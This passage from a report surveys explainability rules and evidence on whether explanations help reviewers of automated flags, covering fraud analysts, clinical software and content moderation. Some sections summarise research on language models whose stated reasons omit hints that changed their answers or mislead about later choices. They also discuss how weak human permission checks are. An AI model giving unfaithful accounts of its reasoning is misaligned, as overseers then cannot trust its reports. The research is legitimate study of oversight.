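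This statement explains the decision about the post, not the model's score. A service can comply without knowing why its classifier flagged the post, as long as a person or other software can identify which rule the post broke and how. Quoting the rule alone would leave out the facts. The structured tags in Calabrese and colleagues' work fit this duty better than a feature attribution because they connect particular words to parts of a rule.

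The duty covers only restrictions, so if a moderator dismisses a flag, nobody has to explain why the monitor raised it. If a user complains about a removal, the service can't decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. When software made the original decision, the statement of reasons may be the only explanation the second reviewer has.

### The FDA's test for clinical software

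US law makes explanation one condition for exempting software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This nonbinding final guidance, issued on 29 January, replaced a version that was three weeks old.

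To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker provide:

- the software's purpose and the clinicians and patients it is meant for
- the inputs it needs, with instructions on how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies
- information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected input values

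The first three items describe the whole model, while the fourth concerns the case in front of the clinician. For example, a warning that a patient's latest blood test is missing could quickly show a clinician why a risk score is unreliable. None of the four items requires showing how much each input contributed to the score. The FDA also wants makers to avoid information overload, one of the few places where these rules account for the time it takes to read an explanation.

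The FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. In one of its examples, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can be exempt from device rules, but the same tool is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that analyses medical images is also a device because it fails the first criterion, so adding a heat map to a chest X-ray doesn't exempt it, however clear the map is.

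Many hospital monitors analyse images or raise urgent alarms, so the independent-review test mostly helps software that gives less urgent advice. A maker can also omit the explanation and accept regulation as a device. The criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible. The FDA's list includes studies of the algorithm's performance, but not evidence that clinicians who see the explanation catch more of the algorithm's errors.

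### A proposal to accept less explainability

The rules above do not prescribe particular explanation methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' 2025 paper, from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, gives some of the reasons. It reviews guidance on models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Few of these texts mention explainability, but most imply it, for example by expecting directors to understand the models well enough to challenge them. Banks must carry out more checks on riskier models, and a model that is hard to explain counts as riskier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability therefore matters most under the guidance for the models that lack it.

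Banks can use decision trees or additive models, which are transparent from the start, or apply SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals to an opaque model afterwards. The paper lists five limitations of such explanation techniques:

| Limitation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not match how the model reached its output |
| Instability | A small change in the inputs can produce a very different explanation |
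| Inability to generalise | An explanation may not hold for a wider population |
| No ground truth | There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete |
| Misleading interpretations | A wrong explanation can look plausible |

The last two are especially awkward for a supervisor. If a bank submits a chart of the main inputs, the examiner has no known right answer to compare it with, and the chart can look clear even if it is wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that banks may need several methods for a complex model, because one may not be informative enough. But if two methods give different reasons, someone still has to decide which to believe.

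Their main proposal is that regulators should sometimes accept less explainability in return for better performance. A bank would first have to justify using a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a range of scenarios. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better and falls only a little short of the explainability standard, the regulator could grant a waiver. The bank would then have to add safeguards such as frequent tests of the consistency of the model's outputs, closer human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, it would also have to be ready to switch the model off quickly. Models that determine how much capital a bank must hold would face tighter limits.

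This approach is sensible for fraud detection in some respects. Cutting false positives may save more review time than explaining flags, as the queue of 10,890 flags showed, and a bank can measure that improvement without examining the model's inner workings. The new US guidance is compatible with this approach because it lets validators compare a model with others instead of measuring its interpretability.

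Relying on human oversight is the weakest part of the proposal. The reviewer is supposed to make up for the missing explanation, but may need that explanation to notice when the model is wrong. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers refused few of the dangerous commands, which suggests that simply adding a person may not be much of a safeguard. Testing and circuit breakers don't have this problem. The proposal also assumes that complex models often perform better. Canada's bank regulator and the Global Risk Institute doubt this in a report the paper cites, and so does Rudin. The paper represents its authors' views, and no bank has to follow it.

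### The tools that financial firms use

Financial firms use explanation methods widely, even where no rule specifies one. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, the most common methods were feature importance and SHAP, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Feature importance usually gives a global explanation. SHAP can give global or local ones, so its popularity doesn't show how many analysts see it on their screens.

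About half of the firms in that survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. A method that explains a model from the outside can still show which inputs affect its output, but not how the supplier trained it.

In a 2023 report by the European Banking Authority, banks mentioned counterfactuals among their ways of explaining machine learning. In a survey published in January 2025 by the Institute of International Finance and the consultancy EY, explainability was the AI issue that financial firms raised most often with regulators. These surveys do not establish that explanation tools help reviewers.

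### What the rules give the reviewer

| Rule | Who explains to whom | Scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Bank's developers to its validators and managers | Whole model | Current, not enforceable |
| Regulation B | Lender to applicant | One refusal | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Whole system | Annex III uses from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer to the human overseer | Whole system and how to read its output | Annex III uses from December 2027 |
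| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | One decision | Formally applies, probably without effect until December 2027 |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Company to affected person | One automated decision | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Online service to user | One restriction | In force |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Software maker to clinician | Whole model and one patient's data | Law in force, guidance not binding |

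Only Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and the FDA's criterion are aimed at the person who checks the output. The two Articles don't apply yet and don't cover fraud detection. The FDA's criterion is a condition for an exemption that many hospital monitors can't qualify for. None of these provisions clearly entitles a reviewer to the reasons for a particular score. SR 26-2 mainly serves banks and their supervisors, and the remaining rules serve deployers, customers and users.

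Rules on what customers must be told still affect reviewers' work, because reviewers often have to write the reasons customers receive. A moderator who removes a post in the EU needs the facts and the rule for the statement of reasons, and software that marks both could shorten the writing. For ordinary fraud flags, neither US nor EU law gives analysts a general right to see why the model raised them. A bank that buys explanations for its analysts is therefore mostly making a business decision, which depends on whether the explanations are accurate and help analysts work better.

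## Tests of explanations without human reviewers

A bank can use software to check whether explanations are faithful to the model and stable before showing them to its analysts. There is no accepted right answer to compare an explanation with, a limitation Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also list, so each test looks for a sign that the explanation is bad. Nobody reads the explanations during these tests, so a good result can't show that a reviewer will work faster.

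### Deleting and nudging inputs

A deletion test removes inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. Software removes an input by replacing it with an ordinary value, such as a known device in place of a new one. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. Suppose a model starts every payment at 0.10 and adds 0.15 for a new device, 0.10 for a new address, 0.08 for a large order and 0.02 for a night-time purchase. It adds another 0.35 if the device and the address are both new. A payment with all four features scores 0.80.

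| Inputs deleted | Explanation A: device, address, order size, hour | Explanation B: order size, hour, address, device |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Three | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average after a deletion | 0.18 | 0.44 |

Explanation A is clearly better, but an explanation that put the address before the device would average 0.19, almost the same as A. The test is therefore poor at choosing between two plausible rankings, though it is good at identifying a bad one.

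The result also depends on the replacement values, as Shapley values do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces this and other common problems to assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

An insertion test starts with every input removed and restores the most important ones first. Insertion and deletion tests can favour different explanations. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared their eight Shapley variants, none was best on every measure. Variants that concentrated the score on a few inputs did better at insertion, while steadier ones did better at deletion.

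To measure steadiness, they changed a case slightly and calculated

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x+\epsilon)-\phi(x)\rVert}{|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)|+\delta}$$

The formula divides the distance between the old and new sets of shares by the change in the score plus a small constant δ, which prevents division by zero. Suppose one more dollar on an order moves the score by 0.001 but the shares by 0.20. With δ at 0.001, the result is 100, so an analyst could see quite different reasons for two nearly identical payments. If the score had also moved by 0.20, the result would be about 1, and the new reasons would be justified. A low result isn't enough to show that an explanation is good, because one that gave the same reasons for every flag would get zero, the best possible result.

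Stability tests can also change the model instead of the case. *ExLightNet* compressed a neural network that detects intrusions in sensor networks so that it could run on small devices. The SHAP ranking of the model's 15 main inputs after compression had a correlation of 0.97 with the original ranking, and the top five were identical. That ranking is an average over many cases, so the reasons for individual flags may have changed more.

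Results on such measures also turned out to be poor predictors of what fraud analysts found clear.

### Randomising the model

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though it could only guess the labels of new images.

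Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed because their maps changed when layers of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative shares disappeared almost immediately. Anyone judging the map by eye could have missed the change. Similarly, a map that traces the edges of the lungs could look sensible to a radiologist even if the network had learned nothing about disease.

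Later work found that these verdicts don't hold in every setting. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. There, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLift SHAP, a version of the DeepSHAP method described earlier, does respond to random weights. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the check on its own network and images. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since a program that coloured pixels at random would pass.

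### Disagreement between explainers

Another test is to run several explanation methods on the same case. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

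The interviews led to six measures of agreement between explanation methods. Suppose one method's top three reasons for a flag are device, address and amount, in that order, and another's are address, device and hour. Two of the three reasons match, so feature agreement is 0.67. Neither is in the same position on both lists, so rank agreement is zero. Other measures compare the direction of each input's effect or the order of particular pairs of inputs.

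Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, to models for four datasets. On the COMPAS data, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. On news articles, where each word is an input, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

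Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things, but a reviewer who sees one bar chart doesn't know which of these it shows. In a follow-up study with about 25 researchers and practitioners, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve the conflict in 86% of responses.

One response has been to train models so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. A bank using such a model would face fewer questions from examiners about conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

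*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a model's inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer-checked proof uses the fact that several models can fit the same data equally well. Suppose one model relies more on a customer's age and an equally accurate one relies more on the age of their account. A faithful ranking has to put a different input first for each model, a stable one has to give both models the same order, and a complete one can't leave the two tied. If a bank retrains its monitor every month, the main reason given for similar flags could therefore switch back and forth, even if the monitor's accuracy never changes. Reporting the two inputs as tied would avoid this.

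### What a share of the score can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only an input's share can work out how the model would react if that input changed. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. First, the shares add up to the difference between the case's score and the average baseline score. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own function.

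The theorem also needs two assumptions about the model and data:

- The input can vary around its present value, and the baseline includes values further away.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bent lines elsewhere.

Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption. Under these conditions, any rule for telling two kinds of local behaviour apart from the shares satisfies

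$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is how reliably the rule detects one behaviour, and specificity is how reliably it recognises the other. Both are measured on the worst possible model for the rule. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the rule can do no better than guessing.

An invented model whose only input is the transfer amount shows why. Its score falls from 0.60 at $0 to 0.20 at $2,500, then rises back to 0.60 at $5,000 and keeps rising. With a baseline of $0, the amount's share for a $5,000 transfer is 0.60 − 0.60, or zero. The share is also zero for a second model that scores every transfer 0.60. The two explanations are identical, even though small changes in the amount near $5,000 strongly affect only the first model's score. The share depends on the model's score at the baseline, which may be far from the case under review.

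The theorem therefore rules out two common readings unless more is known about the model. A positive share doesn't guarantee that raising the input would raise the score, and a share of zero doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose shares are a reliable guide, and it doesn't establish how often people will be misled in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the scores each explanation method gave the inputs would have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about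 as well as guessing.

They recommend running the model again with the input changed. If the score never changes by more than *L* for each unit of the input, the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε within a distance δ is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

after *n* runs at random points. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance. Checking ten inputs that may act together takes about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance. An analyst usually has one fact in mind, such as an address that turns out to be genuine, and could get an exact answer from a button that corrects the fact and rescores the payment. A bar chart gives no such answer.

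Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to more methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out more of the ways the model might treat other cases than the score alone does. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but become informative if there is a limit on how sharply the function can change. These results give Rudin's preference for simple models some mathematical support. They also suggest that a bank could make its explanations more useful by limiting the depth of its trees, or by telling analysts how quickly the score can change around a case.

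People who control a model or its explanation software can also make the explanations misleading on purpose.

### Explanations of false alarms

Even a faithful explanation may not help a reviewer tell fraud from an honest payment. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, a manuscript for which PeerJ Computer Science is seeking reviewers, tests four models, including logistic regression and a random forest, on a public set of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were frauds. The researchers set each model's threshold on one part of the data so that it flagged at most 1% of honest payments, then tested it on another part. The models caught 79% to 83% of the frauds, but even for the most precise model, only 19% of the flagged payments were frauds.

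The researchers then calculated how much of each flag's explanation came from its three largest SHAP values, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the score. The average was about 54% for real frauds and 55% for false positives, so an analyst couldn't tell the two apart by whether the explanation pointed to a few strong reasons or many weak ones. The inputs with the largest values might still differ between the two groups, which this measure doesn't show.

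Similar explanations for true and false positives are to be expected, though. A false positive is an honest payment with features that the model associates with fraud, and a faithful explanation lists those features. The analyst still needs evidence that wasn't in the model's input to tell true and false positives apart, and a neat explanation is not a reason to uphold the flag.

### A language model's stated reasons

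Written rationales need other tests because they don't assign each input a share of the result, so there is no ranking to follow when deleting inputs. One approach is to plant a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) applied this test to multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, acknowledged the cue's influence 59% of the time, versus 7% for a comparable DeepSeek model without that training.

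Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reviewer who reads a rationale that omits the hint might think the model worked out the answer itself.

Models can give unfaithful reasoning even without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on standard benchmark questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is giving the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and supporting it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better but still showed some unfaithful reasoning.

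Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether the stated reasons help to predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 language models short descriptions, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar real case, with and without the explanation. The researchers report the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

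$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of the 30 points still available, so the result is 30%. Across the 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the results ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer were less useful, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a language model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

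About 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although a reviewer who had read only the first explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again.

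Larger models may explain themselves better, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size in two families of open models, but no clear trend among commercial ones.

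*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) uses a test that would suit flag review. A model chose between candidate answers and named a fact missing from the profile of one it had rejected. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. With three small open models and four candidates, this moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The difference was not clear with six candidates or with three other models. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the "missing" fact.

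To apply the test to the coding agent described earlier, a researcher would choose an action that the classifier blocked on the stated grounds that the user hadn't given permission. The researcher would then add a sentence granting permission and run the classifier again. If it still blocked the action, the stated reason would probably not be the whole reason.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models. The same model can give different answers and reasons to the same prompt, and asking it for an explanation can change its performance. One run of any of these tests is therefore weak evidence about a particular rationale. Rastogi avoided random variation by always taking the model's most likely next word, but a company's monitor may not do this.

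### Simulated reviewers

Trials with professional analysts are expensive, so researchers have tried using a model in the analyst's place to decide which explanations are worth a trial. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, did this for the online retailer whose fraud analysts Amarasinghe and colleagues studied. They trained random forests to recognise fraud from what an analyst would see: the 112 facts about a payment, the monitor's score and the six largest shares from an explanation. Each forest learned from 1,000 payments and then judged another 500. The results are the percentage of attainable revenue lost through wrong decisions:

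| Explanation shown | Simulated reviewer | Simulated reviewer without the payment details |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter, a method for decision trees | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| None, score only | 9.7% | not tested |

The differences in the middle column are within the margin of error, so no explanation clearly beat the score alone. The analysts' own results had led to the same conclusion. Martin and colleagues see this agreement as early support for simulation, which would have warned them with little effort that the explanations might not help. But this is a single match between two negative results, both with wide margins of error. A useful screening tool must also identify good explanations, and this comparison couldn't test that.

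The simulated reviewers were also poor substitutes for the analysts on individual payments, because they predicted the analysts' decisions only about as well as the monitor's score alone did. Analysts know things about customers and fraud that aren't in the data, and they don't have time to consider every fact that a random forest uses.

The right-hand column suggests that analysts might be able to save time by skipping most of the 112 facts. With TreeInterpreter, the simulated reviewer did almost as well when it had only the score and six shares. But when Martin and colleagues asked three analysts which facts mattered, the analysts considered all of them similarly important for legitimate payments. Since most flags are false, a shorter screen could remove information that analysts need to clear a customer. Analysts might also open the full record anyway, which would make the review longer.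 Only a trial with people can measure the time saved, because a random forest judges a payment with 112 facts in a fraction of a second.

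## Experiments with fraud analysts

Four studies compared people's decisions on flags with and without explanations. About 200 people took part, but at most eight were professional fraud analysts. All four studies tested feature attributions, and adding an attribution to the score did not clearly make decisions more accurate in any of them.

### Students reviewing simplified alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested SHAP with 159 participants in three groups. Most were students, and they knew the basics of explainable machine learning. The alerts concerned incomes and school grades, which anyone can judge to some extent. As in fraud review, the task was to tell correct alerts from false positives.

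In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates saw five facts about each of ten people whom a random forest had predicted to earn more than $50,000 a year. They judged each prediction twice, first with only the facts and the model's score, then with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the SHAP values and 61% after. A further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than 5 percentage points. In a separate round, participants rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale, averaging 4.74 without SHAP values and 4.81 with them.

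People who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it, and five facts are few enough to take in without help. In a second experiment, Weerts and colleagues changed both the timing of the SHAP values and the number of facts. Fifty-seven people, mostly graduate students, saw 13 facts about a pupil, and each alert came either with SHAP values from the start or without them. The SHAP values again made no clear difference to accuracy or effort, even when they matched the weights other students had considered sensible. The review times didn't fit the assumptions of the statistical model, so the researchers drew no conclusion about speed.

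The explanations did affect what participants thought about. When asked to justify their decision about one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who had seen SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who had not. In the first experiment, groups of students wrote down how they had reasoned. They often took an explanation that matched their expectations as evidence that the alert was correct. This is risky because explanations of false alarms can look just as plausible. Apart from the facts themselves, the groups cited the model's score most often as evidence.

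In *Drilling into dashboards*, a University of Birmingham study, Morar, Baber and colleagues (2019) also found that participants adapted their decisions to a computer's stated confidence. The computer named a pattern of card fraud, a dashboard showed how the payment might fit that pattern, and the participant decided whether the computer was right. Participants spent their time efficiently on relevant information, but they also opened extra windows unnecessarily. A bank that puts all the important evidence on one screen may therefore save less time than it expects.

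### Three analysts and a half-fraudulent sample

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied professionals rather than students. They worked with the online retailer described earlier and three fraud analysts who already used its review system. The analysts could only approve or decline payments, all of which were from November 2019 and had been scored in the review band by the retailer's random forest.

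The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the score as well. Finally, they also saw an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, with 300 payments for each method. Every explanation listed the six inputs that affected the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent.

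| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The analysts took a quarter less time with the score, but their accuracy fell to about that of a coin toss. With explanations, they regained between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy and were still faster than with data alone.

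These differences could be due to chance. No explanation method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy or time compared with the score alone. The fall in accuracy from data to score had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if the score had no effect. That is significant at the 10% limit Jesus and colleagues had set, but not at the 5% limit most researchers use.

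The artificial mix of payments also distorts the comparison. The analysts approved most payments, which is sensible when about 15% are fraudulent but causes many errors when half are. If their error rates on fraudulent and legitimate payments had stayed the same at the real fraud rate, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations, so data alone would no longer have come first. People might behave differently in a queue with less fraud, so this recalculation doesn't prove that explanations help. But it does show that the paper's most striking result, that analysts decide best without the model, depends on a fraud rate they never see at work.

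The analysts also rated the explanations after each case, but their preferences were a poor guide to which method helped. They liked TreeInterpreter most and were least likely to agree that LIME had helped them decide faster. LIME was repetitive. It used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, compared with 107 for TreeInterpreter, and listed one input in 90% of its explanations. Yet the analysts were slightly more accurate with LIME than with TreeInterpreter, and on the few payments that all three analysts reviewed, they agreed with each other most often when using LIME.

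### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting. The same three analysts reviewed payments they had not seen before, about 15% of which were fraudulent, and could now escalate a case. Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments. Five conditions matched the earlier ones. The other two used fake explanations that listed either randomly chosen inputs or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. If the fakes worked as well as the real methods, any benefit would come from having an explanation, regardless of its content.

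The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because it counts every error equally. Percent dollar regret (PDR) is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R}(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i + \sum_{i \in M}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{i \in H}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of order *i*, *R* is the set of honest orders refused, *M* the set of frauds missed and *H* the set of all honest orders. The other symbols are estimates, based on data and on what the analysts said:

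- λ is what the customer will spend in future, as a multiple of the present order, and equals 3.
- β is the chance that a refusal loses the sale, and equals 0.5, because some customers pay another way.
- δ is the chance that a refusal loses the customer for good, and equals 0.1.
- α is the full cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of the order, and equals 3. The paper writes it as −3, since it treats the cost as negative revenue.

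Refusing an honest $100 order therefore costs the retailer $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Suppose there are 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The possible revenue, including future purchases, is $34,000. An analyst who misses 5 frauds and refuses 10 honest orders is 85% accurate and costs the retailer $2,300, or 6.8% of that revenue. One who approves everything is also 85% accurate but costs the retailer $4,500, or 13.2%.

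The results on this measure hardly differed between conditions:

| Shown to the analysts | PDR | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 71.7% |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 80.8% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 83.1% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 81.7% |
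| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 85.2% |
| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 85.5% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 85.8% |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points instead of lowering it. The analysts refused fewer honest customers but caught no more frauds, and because missed frauds are expensive, PDR barely changed. None of the explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone in PDR, accuracy or either kind of error. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones.

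The experiment could still have missed a real effect. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the fall from 49% caught with the score to 38% with TreeSHAP amounts to roughly eight frauds. That fall could be chance or a costly side effect. PDR is even less stable than a count of errors, because one expensive order can outweigh several cheap ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues' conclusions held when they tried other values for the costs, but this doesn't make up for the small number of frauds.

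### Taking the escalation penalty out of the times

The analysts averaged 79.2 seconds per case with data only and 51.3 with the score. With TreeSHAP the average rose to 67.3 seconds, an increase that chance was unlikely to explain. These averages include the 600-second penalty for each escalated case. Multiplying the escalation rate by 600 and subtracting the result gives the time the three analysts spent themselves:

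| Shown to the analysts | Reported mean, seconds | Escalated | Escalation penalty, seconds | Analyst's own time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 5.9% | 35.4 | 43.8 |
| Score | 51.3 | 2.2% | 13.2 | 38.1 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 3.2% | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 2.8% | 16.8 | 48.8 |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 2.6% | 15.6 | 42.1 |
| Score and random inputs | 56.3 | 1.2% | 7.2 | 49.1 |
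| Score and irrelevant facts | 62.2 | 1.6% | 9.6 | 52.6 |

The score saved 27.9 seconds per case, mostly by reducing escalations. Escalating about 11 payments in 500 instead of about 30 saved 22.2 seconds per case, and the other 5.7 seconds were the analysts' own time.

TreeSHAP added 16 seconds per case compared with the score alone. Of these, 10 seconds were the analysts' own time, and the other 6 came from five more escalated payments out of 500. A difference of five payments could easily be chance, so the 10 seconds are the more informative figure. All three real methods added 4 to 11 seconds to the analysts' own time. With TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, the analysts spent longer on a case than they had with the data alone.

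The reported mean time is 11 seconds lower with the fake explanations that showed random inputs than with TreeSHAP, mainly because analysts escalated fewer payments (6 compared with 16). They spent about as long on each case in both conditions. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a senior review takes 600 seconds (10 minutes). If it took more than about 18 minutes, random explanations would appear to save time over the score alone.

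The researchers ran statistical tests on the reported means but not on the separated times, so small differences in the last column may be due to chance. Still, nothing in that column suggests that explanations made the analysts' own work faster.

### The fixed order and the three analysts

The analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order: data only, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the two fake ones. Jesus and colleagues had also gone from data to score to explanations. Anything that changes as people work through hundreds of cases can therefore be mistaken for an effect of what was on the screen.

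Practice makes people faster, so it may account for part of the time the score seemed to save. It can't easily account for the slowdown with explanations, because the analysts had more practice by then. Tiredness or novelty could account for that slowdown. TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw in this experiment, and they may have read it more carefully than they would after a month.

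Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts did well on time with the fake explanations because they had learned by then to ignore unhelpful ones. The separated times don't fit this well, since the analysts spent longest on each case with the fakes. Their rate of escalation had fallen, though, and the share of payments they approved rose almost steadily through the experiment, from 72% to 86%. The analysts may have become more lenient, which would also explain why they caught fewer frauds in the later conditions.

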